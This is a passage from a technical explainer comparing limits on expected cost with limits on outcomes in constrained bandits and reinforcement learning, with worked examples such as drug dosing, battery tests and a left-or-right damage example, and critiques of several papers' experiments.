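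Setting κ too low also raises the risk of exceeding the threshold. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2 but the user sets κ to 0.1, the dose of 0.20 exceeds the threshold for about 6% of patients instead of at most 1%. Dragazis and Pacchiano suggest replacing an unknown κ with an upper estimate from data, which protects against this but lowers the doses.

### The synthetic experiment

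Dragazis and Pacchiano compared their algorithm with a baseline that limits only the expected cost. They drew θ, μ and the patient descriptions at random, scaled each to length 1, and used 5 and 10 dimensions. They ran each setting for 10,000 rounds with five random seeds and counted how often the incurred cost exceeded τ.

| Threshold τ | Their algorithm | Expected-cost baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 23.9% |
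| 0.5 | 0.02% | 20.2% |
| 1.0 | 0.02% | 13.2% |

Over 10,000 rounds, these rates amount to about 2 violations for their algorithm and between 1,300 and 2,400 for the baseline.

The paper doesn't give the δ, noise level or dimension behind these figures, so a reader can't compare the 0.02% with the failure rate the user allowed. The model explains why the rate is the same at every threshold. Whenever the dose is below a full one, the algorithm sets it so that the cost exceeds τ only if the noise exceeds the margin plus any allowance the learner has added for estimation error. Changing the threshold changes the dose but not this condition.

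At τ = 1.0, the baseline is effectively unconstrained. Because μ and x both have length 1, the mean cost of a full dose can't be above 1, and every dose satisfies the limit on expected cost. The 13.2% violation rate therefore comes entirely from noise. If the noise is normal, its standard deviation must be at least about 0.8 to produce that many violations.

With noise that large, the outcome constraint allows only tiny doses. For κ = 0.8 and δ = 0.01, the margin is about 2.4. At τ = 0.1, this limits a patient with c(x) = 0 to an effective dose of about 0.04, whereas the baseline may give a full dose. The table reports violation rates but not reward, and a learner that never gave any drug would have had a violation rate of 0%. The experiment confirms that a limit on expected cost leaves outcomes exposed to noise, but it doesn't show how much benefit patients lose under the outcome constraint.

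The paper also doesn't make clear what the baseline does. It says the baseline enforces the constraint in expectation, as Pacchiano and colleagues do, but they have one algorithm that limits the expected cost of a mixed policy and another that limits the mean cost of each action. The choice affects how many rounds exceed the limit τ. For the patient with c(x) = 0.2 and normal noise with standard deviation 0.1, a constant z of 0.5 leads to a cost above τ = 0.1 in half the rounds. A policy that gives a full dose half the time and nothing otherwise has the same expected cost and exceeds τ in only 42% of rounds, but the excess, averaged over all rounds, is more than twice as large.

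Dragazis and Pacchiano acknowledge that a direct comparison is "not entirely appropriate" because the baseline was not designed to limit outcomes. A fairer test would lower the baseline's threshold until both algorithms had the same violation rate, then compare their rewards.

They also tested a variant that gives the cautious first-round dose half the time and otherwise follows the main algorithm. It had similar regret and needed less computation.

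### The battery test

A separate test used NASA data on aging lithium-ion batteries. Current replaced the dose, the change in voltage was the reward, and temperature was the cost. A language model turned the records of the previous five time steps into a list of 2,048 numbers, which served as the context.

Dragazis and Pacchiano fitted a linear model to about half of the data, roughly 100,000 samples, and treated the fitted parameters as the true ones. They then ran the algorithm on the rest with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2, and reported its regret and the variant's.

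They didn't report how often the temperature exceeded the threshold, so we can't tell from this test whether the outcome constraint held. They also treated the fitted model as the truth, so the test doesn't show whether temperature really follows a linear model with noise that scales with the current, as the safety guarantee requires. The test does show that the algorithm can run with thousands of measurements per round, in about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. They leave a thorough study in clinical settings for future work.

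## Does the same gap appear when actions have later consequences?

In a bandit, an action affects only its own round. Reinforcement learning covers the many problems where an action also affects what comes next. For example, a drug given today can change a patient's condition tomorrow, and therefore which treatments are safe. At each step the learner is in some state, such as the patient's current condition, and chooses an action. It receives a reward, incurs a cost and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. An episode is a series of steps, such as one patient's course of treatment. A policy now assigns each state a probability distribution over actions.

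The standard model with costs is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It limits the expected total cost of an episode:

maximize E[total reward in the episode]

subject to E[total cost in the episode] ≤ B

If an episode has one step and one possible state, this is the policy constraint with τ = B. Pacchiano and colleagues describe a limit on the expected cost of every episode as the extension of their constraint to reinforcement learning, with episodes replacing rounds.

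### What the limit on an episode averages over

The limit on an episode applies to a cost averaged over steps and random changes of state, as well as over the draw of the action and the noise in its cost.

Suppose an episode has ten steps and the limit B on expected total cost is 1. A policy meets this limit if it incurs a cost of 0.1 at every step, or no cost for nine steps and a cost of 1 at the last. Now suppose one patient in ten develops a complication at the start of treatment, and the policy incurs a cost of 1 at every step for these patients and 0 for everyone else. The expected total is again 1, but the total for a patient with the complication is 10. The doctor knows about the complication before giving these patients the treatments, but the limit still allows them because it applies to the average over all patients at the start of the episode.

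### The left-or-right example

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) give a very small example in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*. The learner starts in a state with two actions. Going left earns a reward of 1, causes one unit of damage and returns the learner to the same state. Going right ends the episode.

Suppose the expected damage per episode may be at most c. (In this example c is a limit, not the mean cost of an action.) A policy that looks only at the current state has to go left with the same probability p at every step. The expected number of left moves before the first right move is p/(1 − p), and setting this equal to c gives

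p = c/(1 + c)

With c = 5, the learner goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. The damage exceeds 5 if the learner goes left at least six times in a row, which has probability (5/6)⁶, or about 0.33. The standard deviation of the damage is about 5.5, more than its mean of 5.

Now suppose damage may never exceed 5 in any episode. The best policy goes left five times and then right, so its damage is always exactly 5.

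| Damage in the episode | Expected damage at most 5 | Damage never above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% of episodes | never |
| 1 to 4 | 43% | never |
| 5 | 7% | always |
| 6 to 10 | 20% | never |
| more than 10 | 13% | never |

Castellano and colleagues show the same contrast in histograms of the damage for several values of c. The damage is always 5 for the policy with the strict limit but varies widely under the expected limit.

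In the second experiment, going left causes damage only 60% of the time. The learner can then go left more often under the expected limit, with probability c/(0.6 + c), or about 0.89 for c = 5. The distribution of damage stays the same as in the table. The histograms for this experiment show the reward. Under the strict limit, the learner goes left until it has suffered five units of damage, so it always earns at least 5. Under the expected limit with c = 5, it earns less than 5 in about 43% of episodes and nothing in 11%.

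Two of the paper's remarks about this experiment don't match the experiment's setup. The paper describes the rewards under the strict limit as concentrated around 10, but their mean is 5/0.6, or about 8.3. It also calls the policy for the expected limit "essentially insensitive to c", but that policy's mean reward is c/0.6, which grows in proportion to c. The general shape of the histogram does stay the same as c changes, with 0 always the most common reward.

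The expected limit in this example allows the damage to vary but doesn't require it to. A policy that goes left exactly five times has the same expected damage, 5, and the same average reward as the random policy. The random policy's damage varies because its choices don't depend on how often it has already gone left. In the two-arm bandit, by contrast, any learner with low regret has to keep playing the unsafe arm.

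Averaging increases the reward here if the limit isn't a whole number. With a limit of 0.5, the strict version rules out going left, while the expected version allows an average reward of 0.5.

Lowering the expected limit c is a poor substitute for a strict limit. Keeping the chance of more than five units of damage to 1% requires lowering c to about 0.87, which also reduces the average reward from 5 to about 0.87. Any c above 0 still leaves some chance of exceeding five units.

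### Applying the limit again at every step

Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, address the problem of the patient with the complication. They require that after every possible sequence of events, the expected discounted cost of the rest of the episode stays within a limit set for the current state. The policy therefore can't offset the cost of a complication that has occurred with the low cost of patients who don't have one.

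This limit covers only future costs. In the left-or-right example, the random policy with c = 5 has an expected further damage of 5 at every step, however much damage it has already caused. It therefore meets a limit of 5 on expected further damage at every step, even in an episode that ends with a total of 25.

Even so, the best policy may need to depend on the past. In an example by Gan and Mandal, an episode starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and both lead to state 3, where the learner can earn a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The limit on expected further cost is 0 in state 1 and 1 in the other two states. A policy that depends only on the current state can never take the reward, because that would break the limit in episodes that started in state 1. A policy that also depends on the starting state can take it in episodes that started in state 2.

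### Limits in every visited state

Another way to tighten the CMDP is to limit the cost of each step. Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021) do this in two ways in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. Their main algorithm uses an action constraint, which keeps the mean cost of the action taken in every visited state at or below τ with high probability. A later section covers policies that draw actions at random and uses a policy constraint, which they call "milder". It limits the average cost over the draw in every visited state.

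Later papers mention only the first version. Pacchiano and colleagues limit "the expected cost of the action taken at every visited state", where the expectation is over noise in the cost, not over the random draw of the action. Shi and colleagues call this an instantaneous hard constraint. Amani and colleagues add to the confusion by writing in their abstract that both algorithms have "no safety violation". For the second algorithm, this means only that no policy's average cost exceeds τ, so the learner may still take unsafe actions.

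Both versions need a known safe action in every state, but as with the linear bandit algorithms LC-LUCB and OPLB, only the action constraint requires star-convexity. The two algorithms by Amani and colleagues have regret of the same order, and both inflate the uncertainty about reward by a factor of

1 + 2H/(τ − c₀)

where H is the number of steps in an episode. With H = 10, τ = 0.1 and c₀ = 0, the factor is 201. For a single step it would be 21, the same as LC-LUCB's factor for a safe action with no reward. The factor grows with H because one overly cautious step can reduce the reward from all the later ones.

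Amani and colleagues tested the main algorithm in simulations with 10,000 episodes of three steps each, and it never broke the limit. They compared it with an algorithm that doesn't enforce a limit and instead subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward. A larger penalty led to fewer violations but less reward.

### Safe actions that lead to unsafe states

Because Amani and colleagues assume that every state has a safe action, their learner can check the safety of each step separately. That assumption often fails. A car can accelerate on an empty road without violating a safety constraint, but it may then reach a bend too fast for any braking or steering to prevent a crash.

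Shi and colleagues allow for unsafe states like this, in which every action might break the limit. Their learner works backwards from the last step of the episode. It accepts an action only if, for every state the action could lead to, a high estimate of the cost of moving there is within the limit and the learner has already marked that state as safe for the next step. The limit therefore doesn't average over changes of state, although it still averages over noise in the cost.

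The learner must know in advance both a safe way through the whole episode and which states each action can lead to, though it doesn't need to know how likely those states are. If it wrongly believes that the best action can lead to an unsafe state, it may never try that action. It may also end up in an unsafe state if it doesn't know that an action can lead there.

Over K episodes, the regret is at most of order dH³√(dK)/Δ, up to logarithmic factors. Here Δ is the safety gap minus an allowance for how much an action's cost can vary with the state it leads to. If the allowance uses up the whole gap, the theorem gives no guarantee. Shi and colleagues also prove that, when K is large enough, every safe algorithm has a regret on some problem of at least the larger of

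dH√K/(16√2) and H/(24Δ²)

The second expression contains the same squared gap as the lower bounds for bandits.

### Limits on the total in every episode

Many small costs can add up even if each step stays within its limit. The strict limit in the left-or-right example prevents this because it applies to the total damage and must hold with probability one.

A policy that looks only at the current state can't make good use of such a limit. In the example, any fixed nonzero probability of going left could lead to a sixth unit of damage, so the only such policy that meets the limit always goes right and earns nothing. Castellano and colleagues prove that also tracking the remaining budget, which starts at 5 and falls by 1 with each unit of damage, is enough. For every action in every state, they compute the smallest budget that is certain to be enough if the learner acts as carefully as possible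 afterwards. Going left requires a budget of 1, even if it causes damage only 60% of the time.

To find these budgets, the learner has to know which outcomes are possible but not their exact probabilities. With S states, A actions and a smallest nonzero probability of μ, it needs

(1/μ) × ln(2S²A/δ)

trials of each action in each state. For ten states, two actions, μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 900 trials each, or 18,000 in total. Some of these trials cause damage themselves, so the method suits a simulator better than a clinical trial.

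*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* requires the cost accumulated so far to stay within the budget after every step. If costs are never negative, this is the same as limiting the final total, since the total never falls. The two limits differ when a cost can be negative, as when a car refuels. A car with a 50-liter tank that burns 60 liters and then takes on 40 uses a net 20 liters, but it would have run out of fuel before refueling.

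Neither limit restricts the cost of a single step. With a budget of 1 per episode, a learner facing the two-arm problem at every step could still play arm 2 once in each episode.

(The similarly named *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "anytime" for a much weaker requirement. There the expected total cost must stay within the limit at every iteration of the learning algorithm, with a set level of confidence, so individual episodes can still exceed it.)

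### How hard is it to find the best policy?

The table compares four of these limits for a learner that already knows all the probabilities, rewards and costs.

| What must stay within the limit | What the best policy may need | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| expected total cost of an episode | random choices | a linear program |
| mean cost of every action taken | no random choices | no harder than without a limit |
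| expected further cost at every step | random choices and memory of the past | close approximation in polynomial time |
| accumulated cost at every step of every episode | memory of the cost so far | NP-hard |

Random choices can increase the reward under an expected limit but not under an anytime limit. An anytime limit must hold whichever action the policy draws, so the learner can instead take the most rewarding of those actions and still meet the limit.

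The problem in the last row is hard because costs no longer average out. For example, a learner might take or leave one item at each step, with the item's value as the reward, its weight as the cost, and a limit on the total weight. Finding the best policy then means solving the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* also proves that with two or more budgets, it is NP-hard even to find a policy that meets them all.

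A tiny change in cost can also have a large effect. With a budget of 1, two items that weigh 0.5 each fit, but only one fits if each weighs 0.501. Under a limit on expected cost, the learner could still take both items in almost every episode.

Computation becomes much easier if the learner may exceed the budget by a small amount ε. With this leeway, the method in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* achieves the full optimal reward in polynomial time, as long as no single cost is extremely large. The learner doesn't need the leeway when there is only one constraint. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, rounds rewards instead of costs, which keeps the cost within the budget but gives up a little reward.

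McMahan's method also covers limits on expected cost when the policy cannot randomize. Someone might want this restriction for a self-driving car, so that it doesn't change lanes at random. Without randomization, even the problem in the first row of the table becomes NP-hard.

*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extends these results to chance constraints, which allow the total cost to exceed a limit with a small probability. The method achieves the optimal reward but may exceed the limit by ε, and no efficient method can do better in general unless P = NP. It can also combine different types of limits, such as one on expected cost and one that must hold in every episode.

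Gan and Mandal find that allowing memory makes the problem easier under their limit on expected further cost. Finding even a nearly optimal policy among those that depend only on the current state is NP-hard. With memory, their algorithm comes within ε of the best reward and exceeds each limit by at most δ. It computes which combinations of expected reward and expected further cost are achievable from each state. While acting, the learner has to remember only the combination it is aiming for. The running time is polynomial for a single type of cost but grows exponentially with the number of types, and the method requires a known model of the environment.
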